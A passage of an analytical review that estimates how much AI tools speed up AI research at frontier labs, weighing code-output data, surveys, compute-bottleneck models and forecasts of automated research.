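This estimate of the uplift barely depends on how easily code can replace other kinds of work. If code can't easily replace them, researchers spend the time they save on other tasks, and AI must have made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive to yield eight times the code. If it can, they code for most of the day, and each hour needs to be only about five times as productive. The uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91 over this range. It depends far more on the share of time that coding used to take, and would be 1.9 at a share of 30% and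 4.3 at 70%.

The weakest part of the argument is its use of the amount of code to measure useful work. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough correction for this lowers the uplift to about 2. When code is easy to produce, people also tend to build things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing a project's task list. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long as a person's and half of it is nearly worthless, the eightfold increase shrinks to 2.7-fold and the uplift to 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree. He also notes that AI probably helps with work other than coding, which would raise the figure.

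The quarterly figures help with timing. The table uses Kwa's square root, then Greenblatt's weight of 0.55 for labour, and finally the assumption that software and computation used to contribute equally to progress.

| | Code per contributor | Researcher uplift | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 2.5× | 1.6× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Q1 2026 | 5.8× | 2.4× | 1.6× | 1.3× |
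| Q2 2026 | 8× | 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.4× |

On these figures, AI's effect was too small to explain a doubling in late 2025, which agrees with METR's view that other factors mattered more at first. By mid-2026, AI could explain a speed-up of about 40%, which is within METR's range but well short of a doubling.

### What researchers report

Researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them may be wrong. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers had little practice with AI tools, so today's researchers may judge better.

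Survey results also depend on whether the question asks about speed or value. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median answer was that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4- to 2-fold. People use AI most on the tasks it speeds up most, including some they would otherwise have skipped. Respondents estimated that AI raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and predicted 2.5-fold for March 2027. These figures are well below the uplift in Cotra's calculation, though most respondents did not have access to Anthropic's internal models.

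Surveys can also understate what AI can do. Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the lowest answer option was "<50% chance", so a respondent who chose it might have meant 1% or 49%. Anthropic told staff in the survey that it would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". Five people at first gave higher answers, and Anthropic followed up only with them. Four then put the chance below 50%, and the fifth never answered the question directly. METR also objected to the question, because AI can greatly speed up research long before it can replace a researcher.

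### Will experiments become the bottleneck?

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people draw from Anthropic's speed-up. He is fairly sure that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but less sure that progress will then keep accelerating without more computation. For that to happen, better models must supply more research labour, the labour must raise total research effort, and the effort must produce better models.

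He finds the first link much stronger than he expected, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in useful labour.

The link from labour to total research effort is less certain, because researchers still have to run experiments, which need computation. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, enough extra labour can always make up for a lack of computation. If labour replaces computation less easily than the formula assumes, there is a limit to how much extra labour can increase research effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily labour can replace computation. The table gives the gain in research effort when only labour grows and the two inputs start with equal weight.

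| Labour uplift | Cobb-Douglas (elasticity 1) | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2.0× | 1.8× | 1.6× | 1.2× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 2.4× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| 100× | 10× | 3.7× | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| Unlimited | No limit | 5.0× | 2.0× | 1.2× |

Davidson argues that if extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace, the strongest bottleneck theories are wrong, which would rule out the last column of the table. But the middle columns differ little from Cobb-Douglas at a fourfold uplift and enormously at a hundredfold, so today's data can't show whether experiments will become a limit later. Davidson always considered a later limit of this kind the most plausible bottleneck. He adds that some algorithms may help only in larger training runs, in which case software progress would slow if computation stopped growing. METR found no foreseeable bottlenecks, which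 counts somewhat against both worries, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

Davidson made only a small update on the link from effort to better models. Part of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning, rather than from more effort. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should give this explanation more weight, since the speed-up must have some cause. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if the loop never accelerates.

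### Can AI do the research itself?

OpenAI believes it already has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to Fortune (2026). If an agent-workday were worth as much as a researcher's day, OpenAI would have about four times the labour its researchers provide alone, but agent-workdays measure effort rather than results.

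Agents also help more with some parts of research than with others. As Kwa notes, Anthropic said in April that AI had mainly sped up its engineering work, not its research judgement. If so, people would still choose what to investigate, while AI did much of the testing.

METR thinks progress could speed up massively at a company where AI runs every experiment and analyses the results, even if people still set the overall direction. But if decisions that only people could make took a tenth of each project's former working time, AI could raise the output of research labour at most tenfold. Cotra estimates that Anthropic already gets about that much uplift today, so more would require AI that can also choose what to investigate.

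OpenAI aims to build such a system, which would set its own research questions, by March 2028, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz quotes a faster forecast from Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to predict that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research might be almost fully automated by the end of that year. This forecast will prove too early if research judgement is harder to automate than the work AI has taken over so far.
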